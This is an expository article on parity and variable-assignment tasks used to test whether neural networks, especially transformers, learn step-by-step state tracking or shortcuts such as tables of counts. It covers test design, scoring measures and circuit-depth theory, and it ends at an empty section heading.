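# Parity and variable-assignment tasks as tests of whether neural networks learn the intended algorithm

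## The two tasks and the idea of an intended algorithm

Parity and variable assignment are two small problems that researchers use to find out what procedure a neural network has learned. In the parity task, the network receives a string of bits (zeros and ones) and must output whether the number of ones is odd or even. In the variable-assignment task, it receives a short program made of assignments, such as `b = not a`, and must output the final value of a named variable. A few lines of ordinary code solve either task for inputs of any length. The tasks are useful mainly because everyone agrees on what a correct procedure looks like, so researchers can compare it with what the network does, which they can't do for translation or essay writing.

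### Solving the tasks one step at a time

Take the string 10110. Read it from the left and keep a single running note: 0 if the number of ones so far is even, 1 if it is odd. The note starts at 0. The first bit is a one, so the note flips to 1. The second bit is a zero and changes nothing. The third flips the note back to 0, the fourth flips it to 1 again, and the last leaves it alone. The running values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the final 1 gives the answer: odd. (The string has three ones.)

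A program yields to the same treatment, with more to write down. In this one every variable is Boolean, meaning that it holds either True or False:

```
a = True
b = not a
a = a and b
```

Suppose the question is what `a` holds at the end. The first line sets `a` to True, and the second sets `b` to False. The third computes "True and False", which is False, and overwrites `a` with the result, so the answer is False. Anyone who only searches the program for a line that gives `a` a plain value will get it wrong. The Google study *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used programs of this type, written in valid Python with a Boolean assignment on each line and a question about the variable on the last one.

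The information that one carries from step to step is the state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the general rule as

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the state after step $t$, $\sigma_t$ is the input at that step, and $\delta$ is a fixed function that stays the same throughout. In words: next state = f(state, input). For parity the input is a bit and the function is "flip on a one, otherwise do nothing". For a program the input is a line of code, and the state is the list of current values of the variables.

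The state keeps only the information about the past that can still affect the answer. The strings 10110 and 1 differ in length and number of ones, but both end in state 1, so adding the same bits to each gives two strings with the same parity. One bit of memory is therefore enough for a string of a million bits. A program needs one memory slot per variable, because a later line may use any of them. Two Boolean variables can be in four joint states, and ten, the most that Anil and colleagues put in a program, can be in 1,024.

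An assignment can also erase a variable's earlier value. The line `a = True` has the same effect whatever `a` held before, so some lines of a program may not affect the answer. In parity, by contrast, flipping any single bit flips the answer.

Parity is of interest mainly as a simple case of state tracking, which means keeping a state correct through a sequence of updates. Many other tasks require this too. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, treat chess moves, variable assignments and swaps of objects as updates of the same general kind, with parity as a two-state case. They also point to software agents that work with an interface over many turns, which can fail by losing track of the current situation.

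The intended algorithm is the step-by-step update that the test designers have in mind. It uses the same rule at step 1,000 as at step 1, so a network that had learned the rule from short problems would have nothing more to learn for long ones.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Whether a network can easily run such a rule depends on how it processes a sequence, and two designs matter here. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a single memory, its hidden state, with the same learned function at every step: $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $h_t$ is the memory and $u_t$ is the current input. This equation has the same form as the state rule. Liu and colleagues note that a recurrent network can simulate any rule of this form as long as $g$ can represent a single step.

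Sequential updating is slow. A sequence of 1,000 items takes 1,000 updates, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer to remove this wait, and most of today's large language models descend from it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers (the original had six on its input side), so a string of 1,000 bits passes through the same number of layers as a string of five. Within a layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time.

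A transformer could run the intended algorithm by using one layer for each step, but only on strings with no more bits than it has layers. To handle longer strings, it has to combine many inputs at once. Counting suits it well because it can average the bits over all positions, and multiplying that average by the string's known length gives the number of ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues contrast the two designs by what each requires. A recurrent network has access to earlier inputs only through its hidden state, so it must update that state as each input arrives. A transformer keeps the whole input available and can compute the current state from scratch at every position. This difference explains why researchers had different expectations for the two designs on these tasks, but it does not determine what either network will learn from examples.

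### Why right answers do not reveal the algorithm

Suppose a network has trained on strings with up to 20 ones and now gets all such strings right, including strings that were not in its training data. It might be keeping a running state that flips at each one, or it might be counting the ones and looking up the total in a table it built during training (0 is even, 1 is odd, and so on up to 20). Both procedures give the same answer on every string with at most 20 ones. On a string with 21 ones, the running state flips once more and gives "odd", but the table has no entry for 21. A network using the table will still output something, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be.

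Testing a network on new strings of the same length does little to show whether it learned the intended algorithm or a table that lists the parity for each count of ones. The test does rule out memorization of whole strings, because there are 2^100 strings of 100 bits and a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. But a table of counts for those strings needs only 101 rows, and only about three in every 100,000 random 100-bit strings have fewer than 30 ones or more than 70. A network with correct entries for the 41 counts from 30 to 70 and arbitrary entries elsewhere would score above 99.99 percent.

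The failure here comes from the table, not the counting. A network that counted the ones and then applied a real odd-or-even rule to the total would be right at every length, even without keeping a running state. But networks do not naturally apply such a rule. In the construction that Liu and colleagues analyze, attention computes the total, and the small network after it has to memorize which totals are odd unless its designers build in a periodic function.

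An experiment on plain counting casts doubt on whether a network would notice the pattern odd, even, odd, even and extend it by one row. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small transformers to number each symbol in sequences of up to 50 symbols. They also showed the networks the list of numbers up to 100 in order, so that 51 would not be a new word. With three of the five position encodings they tried, networks of two and four layers got everything right up to 50 and nothing right from 51 to 100. With the other two, the networks failed even on the short sequences. The networks could learn from neighboring pairs in the list that 51 comes after 50 and still not label the 51st symbol "51".

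Four-layer transformers avoided this failure and generalized beyond the training range under other training formats, though the position encoding that worked for one form of counting did not work for another. Older recurrent designs succeeded at every version of the task.

We can therefore tell whether a network has learned a reusable rule or a table by testing it on inputs the table doesn't cover. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020) applied this idea by training a network on a single example, in which the input is some number of a's and the output is the same number of b's. That example fits both the rule "one b for each a" and the rule "always write this many b's". They then tested the network on inputs up to ten symbols shorter or longer to see which rule it had learned.

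Researchers usually test networks on parity and variable assignment by training them on short problems and evaluating them on longer ones. Solving problems longer than any in the training data is called length generalization. Test problems are in-distribution if they match the training data in kind and length, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

There are also practical reasons to vary length. Anil and colleagues found that long examples are much rarer than short ones in both a public archive of formal proofs and a set of worked mathematics solutions, so a model that can handle only familiar lengths will be weakest where data is scarce.

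A failure on longer strings can have more than one cause. Longer strings have more ones, but they also have positions that never occurred in training, and Chang and Bisk warn that unfamiliar positions alone can make a transformer fail. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues ruled out this explanation by fixing every string at 30 bits and varying only the number of ones.

### From perceptrons to language models

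Parity was a test for neural networks long before anyone used it to study input length. It first became well known through *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), a book about the simplest learning machines of the day. A perceptron, in Minsky and Papert's sense, runs many small tests on an input, multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. The interesting case is when each test depends on only a few parts of the input, because the machine is then combining local evidence into a decision about the whole input.

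Two years earlier, Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had proved that no such machine can compute parity. At least one of the tests has to depend on every input. To see why, suppose each test depends on at most K of the n inputs. Parity depends only on how many inputs are on, so averaging the weights over every reordering of the inputs leaves every answer correct. The weighted sum is then a polynomial of degree at most K in the number of ones. As that number goes from zero to n, the sum must alternate between not exceeding the threshold and exceeding it. A polynomial that crosses a threshold n times must have degree at least n, so K cannot be smaller than n.

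The scheme is impractical even if large tests are allowed. Suppose each test checks whether every input in a chosen group is on, and the machine must separate odd from even by a fixed margin. With n inputs, the weight on the largest test must then exceed 2^n in size, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

The result is striking because a step-by-step reader needs only one bit of memory to compute parity. This contrast was part of the point, since Minsky and Papert wanted to know which computations are inherently serial and what resources they require when done in parallel. The same question has returned with transformers, which are also highly parallel, although the theorem does not apply to them because attention can draw on every position at once.

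The theorem also covered only what a restricted machine could represent with the best possible weights, not what larger networks might learn. Many readers nonetheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and some still blame it for the field's decline in the 1970s. Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*, casting himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

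When research on networks with several layers revived in the 1980s, parity became a routine benchmark for training methods. *Parity*, a benchmark file that Scott Fahlman maintained at Carnegie Mellon University, records results from 1988 for strings of two to eight bits. Training took about 95 pattern presentations for two-bit strings and about 500,000 for eight-bit strings. Researchers usually trained a network until it gave the right output for all 2^N possible inputs, which left no unseen strings of that length to test it on. They could not test it on longer strings either, because it had exactly N input units. A table of counts would have passed the benchmark, which measured how fast a method could fit a difficult function.

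The variable-assignment task has a more recent precursor. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained recurrent networks to read short Python programs one character at a time and write out what the programs would print. One of their examples starts with `j=8584`, adds 920 to it eight times in a loop, and prints 25011 after two more additions. They used only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with fixed memory, because recurrent networks have the same limits. They were therefore already matching the task to a known step-by-step procedure. But they mainly wanted to know whether training could succeed at all, and they measured success on new programs of the difficulty that training targeted.

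In 2022, Anil and colleagues used the two tasks together to test large pretrained transformers. They chose them because tasks this simple let a researcher compare the learned solution with the true algorithm and see where they differ. For transformers trained only on final answers, the two differed soon after inputs exceeded the trained lengths. Anil and colleagues also measured length the same way in both tasks, as the number of changes an initial state goes through before the question is asked. Even for parity, this definition can be applied in two ways. The string 10110 has length five if every bit counts as a step, but length three if only the ones count, since a zero leaves the state unchanged.

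## How test problems are built and scored

### Longer strings or more ones

A parity problem can grow in number of bits or number of ones, and Anil and colleagues built a test for each. In the first, they picked a string length at random and set each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training strings had up to about 20 bits and test strings up to 40. In the second, every string had 30 bits. They picked the number of ones, between 10 and 20 for training and between 1 and 30 for testing, then placed them at random.

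Holding the length at 30 rules out unfamiliar positions as the cause of a failure, because the training strings had bits in all 30 places. It also makes failure easier to see. Suppose again that a network relies on a table of counts, this time with correct entries up to 20. About 98 percent of random 30-bit strings have 20 ones or fewer, so the network would score about 99 percent on them and appear to generalize to strings 50 percent longer than any in training. Even at 40 bits it would score about 78 percent. In the test on ones, the same network answers correctly up to 20 ones and guesses from 21 onwards.

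Fixing the length creates two problems. First, a 30-bit string with 25 ones is mostly ones, unlike any training string, so a network might fail because of the unusual mixture rather than the extra state changes. Either failure would still show that the network hadn't learned the intended algorithm, which works regardless of the mixture or the number of state changes. Second, few strings are available for testing very high counts of ones. About 155 million 30-bit strings have 15 ones, but only 30 have 29 ones and only one has 30.

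### Generating programs

Variable-assignment programs involve more design choices than parity problems. Anil and colleagues sampled a set of permitted operations, a number of lines and a number of variables, then added lines one at a time, keeping the program valid. They produced two collections, or "splits", of 1.5 million programs each this way.

In the chain-like split, each line computes a value by negating one variable or combining two with "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of the two is true). These programs have two or three variables and 3 to 19 operations. Almost every line feeds into a later one, so a solver has to follow the program from start to finish. The diverse split adds operations with constants, copies of other variables, and assignments that take effect only under a condition. Its programs have 4 to 10 variables and 8 to 32 operations, and many of their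 lines do not affect the answer.

Even the chain-like split is less sequential than it looks. If `b` is False, `a = a and b` makes `a` False regardless of its old value, so a solver can ignore everything that determined that value. Negation never loses information this way. A program that only repeats `a = not a` is the parity task in another notation, because each line flips the state as a 1 does in a parity input.

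### One program, two answers

The following program shows how much can depend on the order of the lines.

```
a = True
b = False
c = not a
a = b
d = a and b
e = not c
print(e)
```

| Line | Value when executed in order | Value if `a` always means its last value | Bears on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = True` | True | ignored | yes |
| `b = False` | False | False | no |
| `c = not a` | False | True | yes |
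| `a = b` | False | False | no |
| `d = a and b` | False | False | no |
| `e = not c` | True | False | yes |

Line-by-line execution prints True because `c` gets its value while `a` is still True, and the later change to `a` does not affect it. A solver that ignores order and uses the last value of `a` everywhere prints False. Without the line `a = b`, which overwrites `a`, both methods would print True, so a test set with few overwritten variables would hardly distinguish them.

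Only three of the six assignments affect the answer. The other three are distractors. The line `d = a and b` is easy to discard because nothing later uses `d`. The line `a = b` is harder to discard because it changes a variable that matters, and a solver can rule it out only by noticing its position in the sequence.

The program therefore has six assignments but a dependency depth of three, the length of the longest chain of assignments leading to the queried variable: `a = True`, `c = not a`, `e = not c`. When a program overwrites variables, this count has to track values rather than names. Treating `a` as the same value throughout would wrongly add `a = b` to the chain and give a depth of four.

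Researchers can vary a program's depth while holding its number of lines fixed, or the reverse. Anil and colleagues took diverse programs with 20 operations, more than any training program had, and sorted them by depth. Accuracy varied with depth rather than with the number of operations.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) made every program 17 lines long, with 16 assignments and a question. Each variable received either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and they selectively discarded programs until depths of one to four were equally common. They also made the distractor chains long, so that a network could not succeed by reporting the digit at the end of the longest chain. But long chains tend to start near the top of a program, and the digit on the first line was often the right answer. At one stage of training,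 a network that relied mainly on the first two lines got 56 percent of answers right, with ten possible digits to choose from.

A test can also change the share of distractors instead of adding length. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used strings of 512 symbols that act as a program with a single one-bit variable. Each instruction writes a bit to memory, reads the stored bit, or marks the next bit as one to ignore. About 80 percent of the training instructions were "ignore" instructions, compared with 98 percent in one test set and 10 percent in another. Every test string could have occurred in training, though many would have been very rare. Because the training and test strings are the same length, failures on this test cannot come from unfamiliar positions.

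### Taking the order away

A network might score well on programs without executing them, by picking up on which operations they contain. To test how much such cues help, Anil and colleagues trained comparison networks on programs with shuffled lines but the original answers. These networks saw each line intact but could not run the lines in the intended order.

Such cues help even in the small program above. Its six assignments can be arranged in 44 orders that run without an error. Of these, 28 print True and 16 print False. If all 44 were equally likely, a solver that saw the lines but not their order could always answer True and be right 64 percent of the time.

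The baseline is the comparison network's score, which may be well above 50 percent. If a network trained on properly ordered programs scores no higher than the comparison network at some length, its score at that length is not evidence that it executes the program. This comparison does not show which cues a network uses, however, and two networks with equal scores may use different ones.

### LEGO, where order does not matter

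Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, designed a simpler task in which no variable is ever overwritten. LEGO stands for "Learning Equality and Group Operations". A problem is a list of clauses such as

```
a=+1; b=-a; e=+b; d=-f; c=+d; f=+e
```

In a variable-assignment problem, every variable is 1 or −1. One clause sets a variable's value directly, and each of the others sets a variable equal to another variable or its negative. The clauses form a single chain, and the network has to give the value of every variable in it. For example, the clauses `a = 1`, `b = −a`, `e = b`, `f = e`, `d = −f` and `c = d` make `a`, `d` and `c` equal to 1, and `b`, `e` and `f` equal to −1.

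Each variable in a LEGO problem has a single, permanent value, so the clauses work like equations and their order does not matter. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the clauses in every problem. A LEGO problem can still be solved after this shuffling, whereas one of Anil's programs would become impossible to execute. To solve the problem, a network must find the next clause in the chain and apply its sign. LEGO therefore tests whether a network can follow references from one variable to the next, but not whether it can keep a state correct as new values replace old ones.

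Shuffling the clauses also keeps the test from relying on positions the network didn't see in training. In the main length test, every problem has 12 clauses. During training, the network gets feedback on only the first six variables in the chain, but the test covers all 12. The clause for the tenth variable can appear anywhere in the list in both training and testing. As with the 30-bit strings, the solution gets longer while the input stays the same size.

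A weakness of LEGO is that a network can find the value of the last variable without following the chain, by solving a parity problem. The value is 1 if the list contains an even number of minus signs and −1 if it contains an odd number. The example has two minus signs, and `c` is 1. Zhang and colleagues note several small changes that would defeat this method, such as repeating a clause or adding a second chain. Some minus signs would then not affect the variable being solved for, and a solver would have to work out which ones to count.

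### What 50 percent means

Parity has two possible answers, and exactly half of all strings at every length are odd, because flipping the last bit pairs each odd string with an even one. The baseline score is therefore 50 percent, which a network can get by always answering "odd" or, on average, by guessing at random. A network that solved half of the problems and guessed on the rest would average 75 percent.

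Some two-way tests have a different baseline. If both inputs to an "and" are equally likely to be True or False, the result is False three times out of four, so a network may score well on a set of programs that uses "and" heavily by always answering False.

In the parity test on ones, all strings with 25 ones have the same parity, so a network that gives them all the same answer scores either 100 percent or zero at that count. Anil and colleagues saw accuracy swing between zero and nearly 100 percent in this way, and the average over the untrained counts was no better than chance. Chance accuracy is lower when there are more possible answers. The multiple-choice problems in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) have five candidate answers, so chance is 20 percent.

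### Four measures of success

Most studies plot accuracy against length, which shows where a network begins to fail. Averaging over lengths can hide this. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols, tested them on lengths spread evenly from 41 to 500, and gave a single figure for each type of network. On parity, a network that was always right up to 100 bits and guessed on longer strings would score about 57 percent. That is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing throughout, even though the network would have solved strings more than twice as long as any it was trained on.

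Averaging scores over training runs can be misleading. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting conditions were trained on addition and then tested on longer problems. At many model sizes, their scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. An average that falls between the clusters describes none of the models, and a single run could come from either cluster.

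The per-step error rate looks inside a problem. It is the chance that a model gets one state update wrong, given that the earlier ones were right, and measuring it directly requires a model that writes down its intermediate states. If every update is correct with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ updates are all correct with probability $p^n$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this into a formula for the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$:

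$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99 percent accurate on each step has about a one-half chance of completing 69 steps without an error. A model that is 99.9 percent accurate has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. The two would score almost the same on a short test.

The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that the rate rose as their task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Parity adds another complication because two wrong flips cancel out. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of error, only 37 percent of 100-step runs are flawless, but 57 percent end with the right answer. A network that answers immediately, for instance by counting, has no written steps to score. One could still fit an error rate to its accuracy curve, but the number would not correspond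 to anything the network does.

Neither measure accounts for how much training a network needed. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this by searching for the smallest training set needed to learn a task. For each candidate size, they trained a model 15 times, once for each combination of three learning rates and five random seeds. The size passed if at least one run brought the error on a separate set of problems close to zero. They then tried a smaller set if the size had passed or a larger one if it had failed, narrowing the range step by step.

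This rule shows what a type of network can do on a good run, which may differ from what it usually does. If each run had a 10 percent chance of success, at least one of 15 would still succeed 79 percent of the time. The separate test problems span the same range of lengths as the training problems, so a network could pass by using a table of counts. A small sufficient training set means that the network needed few examples to pass, but it may not have learned the intended algorithm.

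Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, argues for a much stricter measure, the zero-error horizon. This is the largest size up to which a model solves every instance, with the wording of the question fixed and no randomness in the output. For parity, a horizon of 4 means that the model is right on all 30 strings of one to four bits and wrong on at least one string of five. The failing string is evidence that anyone can check. Measuring the horizon also doesn't require choosing a range of sizes first. Sato points out that reporting an accuracy does, and that two models can look equally good on a narrow range and far apart on a wider one.

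This measure requires exhaustive testing. There are about two million strings of up to 20 bits and two billion of up to 30, so the measure is practical only for models that fail early or for tasks with few instances. Testing on a random sample takes less computation but proves less. If a model makes no errors on 300,000 randomly sampled problems, that is good evidence that its error rate is below about one in 100,000, but not that it is zero.

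The horizon is also unstable. A single error at size 10 would lower a model's horizon from 100 to 9, and Sato found that rewording the question could change the result. The horizon also doesn't measure how accurate a model is on longer strings. A model that misses one of the 32 five-bit strings gets the same horizon as one that guesses on every string of five or more bits. A horizon of 4 is very unlikely to be luck, since a guesser would get all 30 strings of up to four bits right about once in a billion attempts. But 30 answers are easy to memorize, so a short horizon is weak evidence that a model has learned a rule.

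## What transformers learn from final answers alone

The simplest way to teach a language model parity or variable assignment is to train it on short problems paired only with their final answers. Anil and colleagues did this with LaMDA, a family of Google transformers already trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned four models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), by continuing each model's training on examples of one task. The models had to answer without writing down any steps.

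### Accuracy beyond the trained lengths

The parity test strings were up to 40 bits long. The paper's main text gives the training lengths as 10 to 21 bits, but its appendix gives 3 to 20. Either way, the longest test strings are about twice as long as the longest training strings, so the discrepancy hardly affects the main result. The programs came from the chain-like split, with 3 to 8 operations in training and up to 19 in testing.

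All four models were right nearly every time at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy fell rapidly beyond those lengths. It fell in much the same way for the largest model as for the smallest, even though the largest has about 260 times as many parameters. Pretraining on text doesn't seem to have mattered much either. In preliminary experiments, networks that started from random weights often did about as well as the pretrained ones at both trained and untrained lengths.

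On long programs, the models were no more accurate than the comparison networks trained on shuffled lines, so their remaining accuracy is not evidence that they were executing the programs.

The clearest result came from the test with a fixed length of 30 bits, where models were always right within the trained range of 10 to 20 ones and averaged no better than chance outside it. Outside that range, accuracy at individual counts swung between zero and nearly 100 percent because the models tended to answer 1 (odd) when a string had far more ones than zeros, and 0 (even) when it had far more zeros. A model that answers "odd" for every string of mostly ones is right at 21 ones, wrong at 22 and right at 23.

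Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates and batch sizes (how far each training step moves the weights, and how many examples it uses). The resulting networks had roughly equal loss, a measure of prediction error, on problems of the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer strings differed greatly. Earlier work on other tasks had found that performance on familiar data predicts performance on unfamiliar data fairly well. Here it predicted very little, which is a problem for anyone who chooses models by their test scores. Larger learning rates tended to give better results on long strings, so the main experiments used the largest rates at which training stayed stable. The failures above therefore occurred under fairly favorable settings.

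### Counting ones and resolving dependencies

Anil and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to process the input in parallel. For parity, they proposed that a model counts the ones and then converts the count into an answer, as a network with a table listing the answer for each count would.

The evidence for this is behavioral. Accuracy broke down at the edge of the trained counts, even though every test string had a familiar length. A network that used a table of counts would fail this way, but so would one that relied on another quantity that tracks the number of ones. The share of ones is one such quantity, since it is proportional to the count when the length is fixed at 30.

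For programs, the parallel strategy is to compute each value as soon as the values it depends on are known. In the six-line program from the previous section, a solver can fill in the constants `a = True` and `b = False` in the first round. In the second round it can compute `c = not a` and `a = b`, because both depend only on those constants. The remaining two lines, `d = a and b` and `e = not c`, take a third round. In general, the number of rounds needed for the answer equals the dependency depth. A transformer could use about one layer for each round.

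A solver that executes line by line should find a 20-line program harder than a 10-line one, however the lines depend on each other. A solver that works in rounds should instead be sensitive to depth. This fits the finding that accuracy varied with depth and not with the number of operations. It also fits what Anil and colleagues saw when they tracked a 255-million-parameter LaMDA model during training on the diverse split. The model learned shallow programs first and deeper ones later.

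Sensitivity to depth also explains why the same kind of model can score well on one set of long programs and very poorly on another. The extra lines in the diverse split are often distractors, while those in the chain-like split usually make the programs deeper than any in training.

The depth result is suggestive but not conclusive. In a program of depth one, the queried variable gets a constant value, so a network only has to find the last line that assigns to it. It would get shallow programs right at any length this way, without resolving any dependencies. Success on programs of depth four or five is better evidence, because finding the last assignment isn't enough there. To see the rounds themselves, researchers would have to look at the network's internal activity, as some later did.

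### Merging operations in pairs

Nothing so far shows that a network with only a few layers could track a state through 100 updates, except by counting. Liu and colleagues worked out the general theory in 2022, defining a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of steps.

That definition alone allows solutions that need impractically large networks. A very wide network could store the answer to every possible input in a few layers. It could also split a 100-bit string into ten chunks and give each of ten layers one chunk, with an entry for each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit patterns. For 10,000 bits, the same scheme needs 100 layers with 2^100 entries each. Liu and colleagues therefore concentrate on shortcuts whose width grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

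Their most general shortcut works on operations instead of states. In parity, each bit is an instruction: 1 means "flip the state" and 0 means "keep it". Two instructions in a row always amount to a single instruction. A flip and a keep make a flip, and two flips make a keep. So a solver can merge neighbors without knowing what the state is. For the string 10110010, the merging goes like this:

| Stage | Instructions |
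|---|---|
| Input | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, keep, flip, keep |
| After round 1 | flip, keep, keep, flip |
| After round 2 | flip, flip |
| After round 3 | keep |

The whole string combines to "keep", so the state remains at its starting value of 0 and the number of ones (four) is even. Tracking the running state took eight steps, each of which depended on the one before. Merging took three rounds, and all the merges within a round can happen at once.

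Each round halves the number of instructions, so a string of $T$ bits needs $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ rounds, which is 7 for 100 bits, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. In a transformer, each round takes one layer. At every position, one part of the attention reads the instruction stored there, and another reads the instruction stored a fixed distance back, which is one position in the first layer, two in the second and four in the third. The small network that follows attention combines the two instructions. By the last layer, every position holds the combined effect of the string up to that point.

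The same method works for any task with a fixed, finite set of states. Each instruction can be written as a list of where each state goes. "Flip" is the list "0 goes to 1, 1 goes to 0". Merging two instructions means looking up the results of the first list in the second. This works because the instructions can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same.

For programs, though, the lists get long. Ten Boolean variables have 1,024 joint states, so each line of code becomes a list of 1,024 entries, and merging two lists in the construction by Liu and colleagues takes about a million units at each position. The theorem shows that a shallow solution exists, but the LaMDA models are unlikely to have used this construction. Resolving dependencies in rounds takes far less computation because it never works out what a line would do to states that don't arise.

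### Averaging the bits

Parity has a still shallower solution. In 10110010, attention can weight all eight bits equally and compute their average, 0.5. Multiplying by the length gives 4, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, so the answer is "even". A string of any length takes one averaging step and one remainder step.

Liu and colleagues fit both steps into a single transformer layer. Attention computes the average, and the small network after it stores the table of counts. The table takes four units for each possible total, so longer strings need a wider network.

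In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer can't compute parity and that the minimum is two layers. This is compatible with the one-layer construction above, because that construction uses a wider network for every increase in length, whereas the impossibility result concerns a transformer that doesn't grow with its input. Kozachinskiy and Steifer also construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity with ordinary attention and with position encodings that don't depend on the length of the string. Earlier constructions needed less realistic ingredients, such as attention restricted to a single position.

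### Which tasks need only a fixed number of layers

Like parity, many tasks have solutions with a fixed number of layers, even when the answer depends on the order of the inputs and not just their total.

Consider a program with a single variable, which some lines set to a constant and others negate:

```
a = True
a = not a
a = False
a = not a
a = not a
```

One layer can count the negations up to each line, which gives 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Another can look back for the last line that set a constant. That is the third line, which set the value to False and has a count of 1. The final count is 3, so two negations followed, and they cancel to leave False. The method would need the same two operations for a program with a million lines.

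A theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965 shows how far this approach extends. It proves that every system with finitely many states breaks down into simple parts, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. Some parts are memory units, which hold a value until an input replaces it. The others are groups of reversible operations that can't be broken down any further. The parts form a cascade, in which each part receives the input and the states of the parts before it.

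A system is called solvable if all its reversible parts are counters that wrap around, as parity does after 1. Liu and colleagues show that a single transformer layer can run either a counter or a memory unit. A transformer can therefore track any solvable system with a number of layers that depends on the number of states, not the length of the input. The theorem doesn't give a quick way to find the decomposition, so it doesn't show how training might find one.

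The method fails for some systems, and the standard example is a shuffle of five objects. Five cups stand in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a long list of rearrangements. A shuffle of four cups can still be decomposed. Its 24 possible arrangements correspond to the combined readings of four small counters, which wrap around after 2, 3, 2 and 2 steps (2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24). The first counter records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, which is the parity task again.

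Five cups can be arranged in 120 ways. A parity counter splits these into two halves of 60. No further counter can split the 60 arrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. A network can still merge instructions in pairs, but it then needs more layers as the list gets longer.

Liu and colleagues use a result that David Barrington proved in 1986 to show that if a transformer of fixed depth and moderate width could track the five cups at every length, two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, would be equal. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed number of layers, but their gates can take any number of inputs and compute a majority vote. NC¹ circuits have gates with only a few inputs each, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Whether the two classes are equal is a famous open question. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the view that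 they differ as widely believed but unproven, and the same is true of the claim that no such transformer can track the cups at every length.

Variable assignment includes the five-cup problem, because the lines `t = a`, `a = b` and `b = t` swap the values of `a` and `b`, and a program with five variables and a spare one can use such swaps to carry out any shuffle. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot execute every such program in one pass, however well it is trained.

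Networks run into this limit in practice. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, most with four layers, to combine sequences of 8 to 128 operations such as permutations. Without written steps, the networks' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain sequence length. Networks with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences.

### What small transformers found

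Training may not find a good setting of the weights even if one exists. Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 19 state-tracking tasks. The networks had 1 to 16 layers and trained on fresh sequences throughout. Every sequence had 100 symbols.

Unlike the LaMDA models, these networks learned from the correct state after every symbol, not just the final answer. But they still had to produce all 100 states in one pass, without reading their own earlier outputs, so they couldn't update a state 100 times in a row. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states during training, accuracy held up on parity but fell considerably on shuffles of five objects.

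The table shows the best result from 20 training runs, as the percentage of states that the network got right.

| Task | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving along a line of nine squares with walls at the ends | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffles of four objects | 17.6 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
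| Shuffles of five objects | 11.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Shuffles of five objects, even arrangements only | 23.1 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On each of the 19 tasks, transformers of some depth exceeded 99 percent accuracy. The shallowest successful networks must have used shortcuts, since two layers can't carry out 100 updates one after another.

The difficulty of the tasks did not closely follow the theory. Shuffles of four objects have a solution with a fixed number of layers and shuffles of five probably don't, yet both needed about the same number of layers here. The even arrangements of five objects, which are supposed to be what makes the problem hard, were easier than shuffles of four. Liu and colleagues point out that a task with more states also gives a network more informative feedback, which may be part of the reason. At length 100, merging in pairs takes only seven layers,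 so a 16-layer network is deep enough to do it for every task in the table. This experiment cannot, and was not meant to, distinguish a fixed-depth solution from one that needs more layers for longer inputs.

Ordinary training can find the shortcut, but reporting only the best of 20 runs makes training look more reliable than it is. Among two-layer networks trained on parity, the best got 99.8 percent of the states right, but the median got 83 percent. Some runs made progress and then lost it. In 2026, Ebrahimi and colleagues studied the separate question of how much data a transformer needs.

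### How the shortcuts break

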